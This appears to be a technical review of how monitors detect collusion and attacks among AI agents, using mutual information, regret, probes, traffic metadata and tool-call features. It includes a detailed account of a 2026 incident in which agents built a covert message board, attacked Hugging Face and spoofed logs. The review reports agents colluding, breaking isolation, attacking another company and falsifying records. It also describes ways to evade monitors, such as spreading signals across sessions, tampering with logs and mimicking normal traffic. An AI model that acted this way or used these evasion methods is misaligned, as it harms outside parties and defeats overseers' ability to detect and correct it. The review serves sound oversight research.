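I = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here x is an agent's action, y is an outcome, and p is the share of rounds in which each value or combination occurs. One of Ghanem's examples is a reviewer who signals by opening with either a true strength or a true weakness of the work. Suppose A reviews 40 proposals and opens with a strength in 20 of them. B approves 16 of those 20 and 4 of the others. The four combinations of opening and decision have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so I is 0.28 bits per review. If A's opening and B's decision were unrelated, all four shares would be 0.25 and I would be zero.

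Ghanem expects a value near zero without collusion, which seems too optimistic for this example. A good proposal makes an honest A more likely to open with a strength and an honest B more likely to approve. More generally, agents usually send messages to influence what happens next, so honest messages also carry information about outcomes. Ghanem sets the detector's alarm threshold using runs without collusion, which helps only if honest messages and outcomes are related in the same way in those runs.

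Small samples can also make unrelated variables appear to share information. Suppose the monitor distinguishes 20 ways of phrasing a bid and four possible winners, and sees each phrasing twice in 40 rounds. If phrasing and winner are unrelated, the formula still gives about 1.2 bits of mutual information on average, because the two rounds with the same phrasing often have the same winner by chance. Ghanem plans to use a neural network to estimate mutual information for longer texts. Its estimates are also biased in small samples, so the monitor's threshold has to be based on the network's own results on honest runs.

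Nobody has yet shown that the combined detector works, because Ghanem's results, including the AUROC of 0.99 in one table, are still placeholders.

The paper also derives a limit that needs no experiment. If ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding traffic, measured with natural logarithms instead of base 2, every test satisfies

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + √(ε / 2)

With ε = 0.005 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of cases. If the monitor bases a single decision on 100 independent rounds of the same kind, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. Colluders can exploit this by spreading their signals over many sessions, so a monitor needs identifiers that link an agent's sessions.

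### Measuring the damage

Another approach is to measure how much worse the group's result becomes. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested this with real models on tasks such as assigning software tickets and transferring hospital patients. The agents discuss a plan, then each chooses its own actions, and a formula scores the joint result. The damage, called regret, is

regret = score of the normal result − score with the suspected group's choices

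The calculation holds the other agents' choices at a reference level. If the team normally scores 100 points and the suspects' choices bring this down to 88, the regret is 12. The monitor doesn't have to read the discussion, but it needs to know what each agent chose, which is usually in the arguments of a tool call. It also needs a formula for scoring the team's result, which may exist for ticket assignment but doesn't for most code reviews. A drop in the score could also mean that two agents are bad at the task.

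In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without asking them to collude. Most of the nineteen models they tested tended to collude, judging by the agents' actions and a language model's assessment of their conversations. They also found "collusion on paper", where agents planned to collude but often chose ordinary actions. Measuring regret would not reveal these plans, while an alarm on secret-channel traffic would flag them along with everything else on the channel.

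Some of that traffic may be harmless. In the paper's sample of unprompted secret messages, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the other pick a different one to avoid duplicates, much as colleagues might divide up work in a private chat.

### Honest look-alikes

Other researchers look for collusion in the models' internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take this activity as input, on committees with colluding members. They then applied the probes to blackjack games in which agents counted cards together and signalled in public. For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of collusion from the committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes worked only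 partly on collusion that emerged without instructions. In one set of these tests, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that probes like these detect the instruction to collude, not the decision to do so. They simulated 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, and included agents that resembled colluders but weren't. Some had permission to coordinate in a private channel for an honest purpose. Others received the instruction to collude and refused. One detector, which the researchers rebuilt from a published description, flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal:

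| Type of agent | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Agents with permission to coordinate privately | 76% |
| Ordinary agents | 19% |

The probe method of Rose and colleagues did no better at separating colluders from those who refused, with an AUROC of 0.46.

Mohsin and Rahman also tried a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size. It distinguished colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC against agents that had refused to collude was 0.542, barely better than chance. A test without these look-alikes would have made the classifier seem far more useful than it was.

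Reading the public discussion didn't help much either. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. Even a classifier given every member's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. Most attempts without public advocacy failed, but an operator would still want to know about them.

A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it only works after the vote. Permutation and mutual-information tests that rely on outcomes have the same limitation, so they suit repeated auctions or reviews better than a single decision that causes immediate harm.

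An operator that controls the private channel can test what the channel does. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) studied auctions in which agents passed each other internal model states, lists of numbers that never appear as text. They compared otherwise identical auctions in which agents received a collusive state, a harmless one, or nothing. With the collusive state, the share of lowest-level bids was 17 to 62 percentage points higher than among independent bidders, depending on the model.

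Their detector combined this comparison with the internal states and reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents ran the same kind of model and 0.854 when they didn't. The setup made detection easier than usual, because the researchers built the collusive signal themselves and told the receiving agent to expect one. But the comparison also works with ordinary private messages if the operator can rerun a decision without them. Honest coordination will change the decision too, for example by preventing two agents from doing the same job, so the operator has to check whether the change benefits the whole system or only the agents on the channel.

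## What metadata can and cannot distinguish in experiments

In Mohsin and Rahman's simulations, message length and similar metadata distinguished colluders from ordinary agents but not from agents that had refused to collude. Other experiments also suggest that metadata often shows what agents are doing but is much less reliable for judging whether it is harmful.

### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic

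Most language-model services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption adds a small, constant number of bytes to each piece, so longer pieces are still longer after encryption. The time between pieces depends on how fast the model generates them. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a reply can therefore still record a long series of piece sizes and times.

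Three studies tested what can be inferred from communication metadata. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether metadata could be used to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentPrint, a method for recognising which agent a person is using. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether metadata could be used to identify the model, the kind of request and the task that a team of agents was working on.

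| Study | Traffic observed | What the classifier identified | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | user and model | questions about money laundering | AUPRC of 71% to 100%, depending on the model | about 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | user and agent | which of 50 agents | F1 score of 0.866 | about 0.02 |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | user and model | which of 10 models | 96% to 98% correct | 10% |
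| Pouryousef and colleagues | model's replies to a user | which of 6 kinds of request | 67% correct | 17% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | a team of agents and their model | which of 10 kinds of task | about 86% correct | 10% |

The AUPRC is roughly the classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50% because nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering.

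McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of their question, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions held out of the training data. The AUPRC was at least 98% for 13 of the models, and packet sizes alone were usually enough to reach it.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how a classifier would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projection has the classifier finding a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. But this probably means no false alarms among about 2,340 unrelated questions. For four of those models, the projected precision drops to 10.5% if the classifier has to find half of the target conversations, which is what one false alarm among that many questions would produce. With a sample of that size, the true false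 positive rate could still be as high as 0.13%, in which case fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. McDonald and Bar Or recommend a conservative interpretation.

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do more kinds of things. An agent that generates an image first writes a description, then pauses, then sends a large burst of data. A web search produces one burst for the search and another for the summary. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on packet and byte counts from short time slices, and it distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94% accuracy. They had designed prompts to trigger each agent's main function, which made recognition easier. When an email-writing agent answers a casual health question, its traffic looks much like any chatbot's.

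Pouryousef and colleagues computed 168 statistics for each conversation between a user and a model. The most informative ones described bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in one direction. Bursts alone identified the model 94% of the time, whereas total volume and direction managed only 30%. To identify the kind of request, the researchers used only the model's replies, because the length of a request is a giveaway. The median request for a summary took 1,388 bytes, while no other kind had a median above 283. (The paper's abstract gives higher figures than its detailed results for requests and team tasks, 76.7% and 90.7%. The table uses the detailed results.)

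In the team experiments, two to five agents worked together on tasks such as coding, bargaining or contract analysis. The observer saw the traffic between the agents and their language model, but not the messages between agents. Without statistics on size or volume, the classifier identified the task 54% to 59% of the time. From a single agent's traffic, it identified the task 67% of the time when all the agents could talk to each other, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. A classifier trained on one of these arrangements and tested on the other was right 52% of the time, compared with 83% when it was trained and tested on the same arrangement. An operator that reorganises its agents would therefore need new baselines even if their tasks stayed the same.

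### Countermeasures weaken the patterns but don't remove them

| Countermeasure | What the classifier identified | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each piece | money-laundering questions | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | money-laundering questions | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | money-laundering questions | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Rewording the request | which model | 93.2% | 69.5% |
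| Changing the randomness of the model's word choices | which model | 93.2% | 75.0% to 88.8% |

The first three rows are AUPRC values from McDonald and Bar Or, and the last two are accuracies from Pouryousef and colleagues.

The first three rows understate the protection for most models, because they come from GPT-4o mini, on which the countermeasures worked unusually poorly. For most of the other models tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Dummy packets preserve the speed of streaming but typically double or triple the traffic. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding, which the researchers think probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

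Zhang and colleagues note that large providers already batch and pad their traffic, which mainly protects the wording of replies and does less to hide an agent's workflow, such as a long pause followed by an image. They suggest dummy packets, more batching and traffic shaping, but call a full evaluation an open challenge.

Padding also makes it harder for an operator to monitor its agents with a network sensor. It doesn't affect the platform's log if the log records message sizes before padding is added.

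### Recognising attacked tool calls

Unlike an eavesdropper, a monitor usually knows what the agent is doing and wants to know whether something has gone wrong. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested attack detection on sessions in which agents called tools through the Model Context Protocol. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing files, setting alarms and searching the web.

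The attacks change the arguments of tool calls, the results, or both (82% of cases). For example, an attacker might replace one file path with another, or make a safety check return `false` instead of `true`. The agent often calls the same tools in the same order as it would have without the attack.

The metadata version of the detector used three facts about each call: the tool's name, the length of the result, and a hash of the arguments converted to a number between 0 and 1. The content version used embeddings of the arguments and results instead. For tasks that didn't appear in the training data, the results were:

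| Features | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Content | the same graph neural network | 0.917 |
| Content | neural network without a graph | 0.896 |
| Content | XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees | 0.975 |

If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.640 would catch 3% to 4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The 0.640 is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs. One of the paper's tables attributes the 0.640 to a different graph network, whose AUROC with content was 0.891. Whichever network it belongs to, content raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.28.

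Detectors that used content features still missed attacks and raised false alarms. XGBoost caught 93% of the attacked sessions but also flagged 7% of the harmless ones. If one session in a thousand were attacked, only about one alarm in 78 would be real. In one run, the graph network with content features caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone, for example by swapping one plausible file path for another. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best content-based AUROC was 0.784.

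The content scores for RAS-Eval may also be too high. The harmless sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacked sessions came from one, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector that reads the text could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak acknowledges this but couldn't rule it out, because the dataset has too few harmless sessions from GLM-4-Flash.

### How a detector can memorise tasks

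With a random split of sessions into training and test data, the metadata detector scored 0.898 instead of 0.640. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets. Each task tends to involve its own tools, so the detector can recognise a task from training and reuse what it learned about it.

It can do this without learning anything about attacks. Suppose a dataset has two tasks. The file task has 8 harmless and 20 attacked sessions, and the alarm task has 2 harmless and 80 attacked ones. A detector that recognises only the task would give every alarm session a higher score than every file session, because alarm sessions are more often attacked. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

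(80 × 8 + ½ × 20 × 8 + ½ × 80 × 2) / (100 × 10) = 0.80

On a third task, the same detector would be useless. To prevent this, Zavrak used a task-disjoint split, which assigns whole tasks to training, validation or testing. A 20% test set contains only 16 of the 80 tasks, which helps explain why the results varied so much between runs. The content-based network also scored higher with the random split than with the task-disjoint one (0.992 versus 0.891), but the difference was smaller.

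The random split can be the right test if a company's agents perform the same 80 tasks every day, because what each task normally looks like is then a good baseline. The detector should compare a session with harmless sessions of the same task, but it shouldn't learn how often each task was attacked, since that depends on how the researchers assembled the dataset.

### Two detectors for trace logs

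Zavrak also compares two earlier studies that used OpenTelemetry trace logs. One had a false positive rate of 66.7%, and the other reported up to 98% accuracy. Neither figure measures how well metadata reveals attacks.

The high false positive rate comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026). The detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters, although Zavrak lists it as a tree-based classifier. It was fine-tuned to process the logs, including details such as file paths and web addresses. In a test on 30 hand-labelled traces, it classified 9 of the 15 malicious traces and 10 of the 15 harmless ones as malicious. It classified the other five harmless traces as "suspicious" and none as "benign". With so few traces, the true false positive rate could be anywhere between about 38% and 88%.

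In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, turned the result into a PDF and emailed the report, which the model called data exfiltration. Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. A longer prompt, which explained that most workflows are harmless and gave examples, didn't change the results. But the problem is also more general, because a thief could use the same three steps. The difference lies in who receives the email and whether anyone asked for it.

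In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues trained XGBoost on 16 features, including token counts, delays and the number of steps, to find malfunctions in two agent systems. It was 98.0% accurate on a stock-market assistant and 94.8% on a research-writing assistant. A detector trained only on normal runs reached 96.5% and 89.6%, respectively.

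These malfunctions were easier to find than attacks, partly because the researchers labelled a run anomalous if it called any agent or tool more than once. The features included the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so a classifier could largely reconstruct the rule behind many of the labels. The stock-market data also contained nine versions of each of 525 user requests, one for each combination of three sets of instructions and three language models. The paper doesn't mention keeping the nine versions together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so the detector may have seen most test requests during training.

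The anomalies that both detectors missed were mostly short runs in which an agent chose the wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a similar limit when an agent leaves out something important, because the agent still produces ordinary text and tool calls and the shape of the run barely changes. Reading the text doesn't guarantee detection either. In an experiment the paper cites on agents that wrongly reported success, no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

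### Is activity really easier to recognise than harm?

It isn't fair to compare the 86% accuracy for identifying a team's task with the AUROC of 0.640 for identifying an attack. Pouryousef and colleagues used 247 statistics for the team tasks, including detailed timing, while Zavrak used three facts per call. The traffic studies also trained their classifiers on labelled examples of every possible answer, whereas a monitor must detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

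The two scores that Zavrak's metadata detector achieved on the same dataset are better evidence. The same three facts were enough to exploit familiar tasks but showed little about attacks on unfamiliar ones. Mohsin and Rahman's experiment also used the same metadata for both comparisons and failed on the distinction that mattered.

One result seems to contradict this. Adversarial requests are one of the six kinds of request in the 2026 benchmark, and the classifier found 71% of them from the encrypted replies alone. This may be because models often refuse such requests and refusals resemble each other. Either way, the classifier was only recognising a kind of conversation. It also mistook about 7% of the other requests for adversarial ones, which is far too many false alarms if adversarial requests are rare.

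The distinction also no longer holds when harm requires a different activity. If an agent isn't supposed to discuss money laundering at all, recognising the topic is enough to detect a violation. If a weather agent starts uploading files, its traffic will probably look different, whatever the files contain. By contrast, most of the attacks in RAS-Eval replace one plausible value with another, so they hardly change the activity. Metadata can reveal harm to the extent that the harm changes the sizes, times, order or recipients of messages.

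A monitor could compare the activity it infers from an agent's traffic with the agent's assigned task. For example, it could flag for review an agent that should be analysing contracts but produces traffic typical of database work. At 86% accuracy, though, this would wrongly flag about 1,400 of every 10,000 well-behaved tasks. Where the platform logs the tools each agent called, checking that log is simpler and more reliable.

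### What Zavrak's study leaves open

The experiments don't establish Zavrak's conclusion that metadata is insufficient regardless of the classifier's design. XGBoost did better than the graph networks on content, but Zavrak didn't test it on metadata. Converting the hash to a number between 0 and 1 also removed most of its usefulness, because the closeness of two hash values is meaningless.

The detector didn't receive the length of the arguments, which is the clearest sign of the stolen file in the weather example. Of the features it did receive, only the hash would have changed, and the hash also changes with every new city. The features also left out timing and the identity of the server. Each session involved a single agent, so the experiments couldn't test for collusion.

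The detector used more than metadata to build its graph. The program linked two calls if text from the result of one appeared in the arguments of a later one, so it had to read both the result and the arguments.

Adding timing to RAS-Eval wouldn't be enough to show whether metadata can reveal attacks. The traffic studies found that timing can reveal which model is running, and all the attacked sessions came from GLM-4-Flash, so a detector could score well by recognising the model rather than the attack. A fairer test would run the same models on the same tasks with and without attacks, record the size, time and recipient of every message, and reserve some tasks for testing. It should include thefts that move extra data as well as attacks that only swap one value for another.

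### Metadata is sensitive too

Metadata can reveal private facts about people, even when an operator collects it to avoid reading their messages. Zhang and colleagues tried to guess which of 12 occupational groups a person belonged to from a list of the agents that person had used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all 923 simulated occupations. For 49 real people, the top three guesses, based on which agents they preferred to use, included the right group 69.1% of the time. Three random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

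The guesses improved as more agents appeared in a person's history. Repeated sessions with a medical agent could suggest that someone is a doctor or is ill, while a single session may mean little. The operator's own records are more revealing than an eavesdropper's because they usually contain the names of the agents and tools, so neither the operator nor anyone who steals the records has to infer those from packet sizes.

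Reducing this exposure can also make anomalies harder to detect. If the operator rounds message sizes to the nearest kilobyte, its records reveal less about what people do but also hide the 44 extra bytes of a stolen key. Deleting records after a week limits how much anyone can learn about a person's habits, but makes it impossible to find agents that exchanged a few bits a day for months. Replacing names with codes keeps the interaction graph intact, although someone who knows a person's routine may still recognise it in the pattern of messages.

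## A recorded case: the agents' message board at OpenAI in 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents would misbehave and how, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI misbehaved without anyone planning it. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they turned a shared software repository into a message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

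OpenAI published a technical report on the case on 26 August 2026. On the same day, three outside investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which they analysed the board and the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

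### Notes in a package repository

OpenAI used the repository, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory, to let agents install software packages without internet access. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file stored a note there asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without exploiting a security flaw.

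That board disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the repository after an outage. The next day, the company resumed its ExploitGym tests, in which an agent must exploit a particular security flaw in a program, and started launching tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

On 8 July, agents discovered that they could create directories in the repository's cache and write messages in the directory names. The main board began with a request for help, `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The "zz" prefix kept messages at the top of the list, which the agents' usual tool sorted in reverse alphabetical order.

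Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Traffic peaked on 11 July, when hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

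The two accounts differ on when the main board began. OpenAI dates the first write to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues date the first message to about 23:00. The founding agent had been creating test directories for about seven hours before it asked for help, so OpenAI may have counted the first of those directories as the first write.

### What OpenAI's monitoring registered

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
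|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | a team saw an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | reports no action |
| 27 June | a security tool detected a port sweep | traced it to ExploitGym and the board, but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable, and an alert followed | rebuilt the repository and restricted access to it |
| 19 July | a security tool detected unusual calls concerning identities | began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

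In a port sweep, a program tries to connect to many machines or numbered connection points in turn. A tool can recognise a sweep from connection records alone, so metadata probably triggered the June alert. Metadata probably triggered the 19 July alert too, since a tool can recognise unusual identity-related calls from the type of call and the account that made it.

The responders who investigated the port sweep worked out that agents were using the repository as a message board. OpenAI staff therefore knew about the practice 11 days before agents built the board they used in the attack.

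The outage amounted to a crude volume alarm, with the server's capacity as the threshold. When responders investigated it, they also found an administrator account that agents had created. Agents had created the first such accounts on 26 June, nine days earlier, and an alarm on new administrator accounts could have revealed them sooner.

### Why the early signals had so little effect

OpenAI's explanation is mostly organisational. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. The company also says that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The report doesn't explain why on-call staff thought it unnecessary to stop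 the test on 27 June. A separate review of the company's response processes is still under way.

A more sensitive detector might have made little difference in June, since the existing one had already led people to the board. A rule to stop a test when isolated agents make unauthorised contact would probably have helped more. OpenAI is now writing escalation rules that cover such contact.

OpenAI is also adding more monitoring based on metadata, including detectors for unusual volume and exfiltration on permitted network connections, and a common baseline of monitoring for accounts and networks. It is placing more sensors on individual machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something accesses them.

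OpenAI is also extending monitors that go well beyond metadata by processing a model's written reasoning. It aims to cover every workload in which models have tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI studied the incident and claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it gives no false positive rate. In a test with 30,000 agents, a rate of 0.1% per agent would mean 30 false alarms, any of which could interrupt work.

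### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

Hugging Face collects security telemetry (records of events on its systems) and uses a language model to separate likely threats from everyday noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals revealed the attack.

Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. If three detectors each flag 1% of harmless machines a day and their errors are independent, all three will flag the same harmless machine only once in a million machine-days. But the errors are rarely independent, because a software update can set off all three detectors.

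The disclosure doesn't list the signals or give the time of the first one. Agents first extracted internal data early on Saturday 11 July, and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts:

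| | 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

This peak falls on the same day as the message board's. However, Hugging Face recovered these actions afterwards from logs on a sandbox that the agents had used, so the counts don't show what its monitoring registered at the time. Neither company could compare the two peaks during the attack, because each had only its own records. They made the connection on 20 July, when both investigations turned up the same stolen credentials, OpenAI server name and outside account.

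### Gaps in the record

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their figures don't cover the board in May or the events of 19 July. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their text. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board. The data include no comparable sample of agents that hadn't used it, so nobody can use them to calculate how many harmless agents a detector would have flagged.

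The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making several errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions.

About 7% of the transcripts were partly false. In at least 96 of them, agents had tampered with tool calls so that the log didn't match what had happened. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the log showed the output "SPOOFTEST" and the call returned at once. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to check their transcripts.

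Such tampering also corrupts metadata, because the log may contain the wrong command, output size or duration. In this example the duration revealed the deception, but a more careful agent could have added a delay. A monitor therefore needs some records that agents can't alter.

OpenAI's report is the company's own account of its failure, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. It doesn't give the repository's normal traffic or the number of other alerts staff were handling, so outsiders can't judge how much the port sweep should have stood out.

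### Would volume have revealed the board?

Nobody has published a test of a metadata detector on the repository's logs, so any claim about what one would have found is speculation. Hindsight also makes the useful signals look more obvious than they were.

At first, the board added little to total traffic. The part of the cache that held the board had about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, or roughly 60,000 for each hour since the rebuild. At that average rate, the 1,188 messages posted in the first three hours would be less than 1% of new entries. Launching tens of thousands of agents would also have raised traffic for harmless reasons.

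Over several days, though, the total was probably far above normal. About 1.2 million entries were messages or pieces of files. From an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the other 18.8 million, or fewer than 940,000, looked like ordinary use. By that estimate, the total was more than 20 times what ordinary use produced. Most of the excess came from agents trying to reach outside addresses through the repository, so a volume alarm could have revealed that agents were misusing it without revealing that they were talking to each other.

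A more specific measure is the share of requests that create a new entry. Suppose 10,000 agents each install the same 50 single-file packages. They send 500,000 requests but create only 50 entries, because the repository stores each package once. An agent that posts a file to the board in 180 pieces, which is about the average there, creates 180 entries with 180 requests.

Reading the board also used a lot of bandwidth. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level directories had grown to 14 MB, so an agent that downloaded it every ten minutes would have received 2 GB a day. It is unusual for a directory list to keep growing to that size, although 14 MB is ordinary for a software package.

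### New directories

Directory creation looks like the most promising signal. Installing a package normally takes only read requests, whereas the agents created directories with MKCOL requests, which a gateway can recognise without examining the directory names.

An alarm on any such request from an isolated agent would have gone off at 16:01 on 8 July, if OpenAI's time is right. That was about 60 hours before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face and almost 11 days before the alert of 19 July. This assumes that harmless software in the tests never creates directories in this way, which nobody has reported checking. If that is true, blocking the request would have been better than raising an alarm. OpenAI had restricted the types of requests after the outage, but this type still worked.

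The alarm would have missed another board that agents started on the same day. They requested discussion pages with made-up names from a software-hosting site, and the repository stored those names in its cache. These would have looked like ordinary read requests, so a monitor would have had to detect that agents kept requesting pages that nobody had requested before.

Directory names, like file names, are metadata that can hold content. A log of full directory names would have contained the agents' conversations, but it would still have been possible to count new directories from a log that omitted the names.

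A program could also have measured the entropy of the names. More than a million entries contained pieces of files, generally in base64, which would have scored well above the hexadecimal hashes that often appear in package addresses. The written messages would probably have had entropy similar to that of ordinary text.

### The interaction graph

All the agents already used the repository, so their messages there added no edges to a graph of direct contacts, as is usual with shared storage. A monitor with a log of reads and writes could have drawn indirect edges from the agent that wrote a message to the agents that read it. Since the agents were supposed to be isolated, the monitor could have treated any exchange of messages between them as an anomaly without needing a baseline.

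Harmless caching also creates indirect edges. When one agent installs a package, the repository keeps a copy, and the next agent receives that copy. The monitor would have to ignore entries that correspond to real packages.

Even then, the graph would have been hard to interpret. Any agent that opened the top-level list received every message in it. If all 1,200 agents did so, the monitor would link all 719,400 possible pairs. The monitor could distinguish the board's users from the other agents in the tests, but could not identify which users were working together.

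The message board became more structured after agents invented personal mailboxes on 9 and 10 July. Each mailbox was a directory that an agent created for itself and where other agents put messages. A monitor could have drawn an edge from the sender to the mailbox's creator without processing the text. About 19,500 messages used mailboxes.

The coordinator would have been harder to identify. Wijk and colleagues found its assignments by classifying the text of messages, whereas a count would show only how much it wrote. The monitor would also have needed to know which agent created each entry. The agents shared a login in May and June, so the monitor would have had to distinguish them by something other than account names, such as the network address of each agent's sandbox.

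### Timing

Many agents started or stopped together for reasons unrelated to the board. OpenAI launched them in batches, and a large fraction of the board's users stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. A detector that looks for synchronized activity could have flagged whole batches, including agents that had never seen the board.

A sudden change in where the agents sent traffic would have been more informative. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another posted the method on the board. The share of the board's users taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. A monitor might have detected agents with different tasks contacting the same outside service within hours. But much of that traffic went through intermediaries, which would have hidden the final destination from a simple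 network sensor.

OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Of the tasks discussed there, 93% came from the 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. Long, unsuccessful runs therefore deserved closer attention. Adjusting a monitor's baseline for run length usually prevents false alarms, but here it could have weakened this signal.

Some of the traffic was periodic. Agents wrote scripts that posted regular status messages so that others could tell when a machine had restarted. On Hugging Face's side, compromised machines ran a script that fetched a file of commands every five seconds. Autocorrelation should detect this rhythm within minutes. The destination alone would not have looked suspicious, because the file was in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and the machines' normal job was to process datasets.

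## Agents that imitate normal traffic

The agents at OpenAI overloaded the package repository, but an agent trying to avoid detection by a metadata monitor would keep the measured features of its harmful messages within the baseline. Security researchers call this mimicry.

Some harmful messages look normal without being disguised. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) gives the example of a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The recipients, times and number of emails stay the same, and the sizes barely change. A more sensitive threshold won't help much, because there is almost nothing unusual to measure.

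An agent that knows the baseline can stay within it, for example by keeping every upload below the size that triggers an alarm, but this limits how much it can send. An agent can also increase its traffic so slowly that the monitor's baseline rises with it. This second method removes the limit and needs a different defence.

### Hijacked programs and fake Skype calls

Wagner and Soto studied pH, a detector that learned which sequences of six system calls a program normally made. (A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file.) They took a known file-server attack that pH detected and added calls that had no useful effect. This turned eight harmful calls into a sequence of 135 in which every run of six matched one pH had learned.

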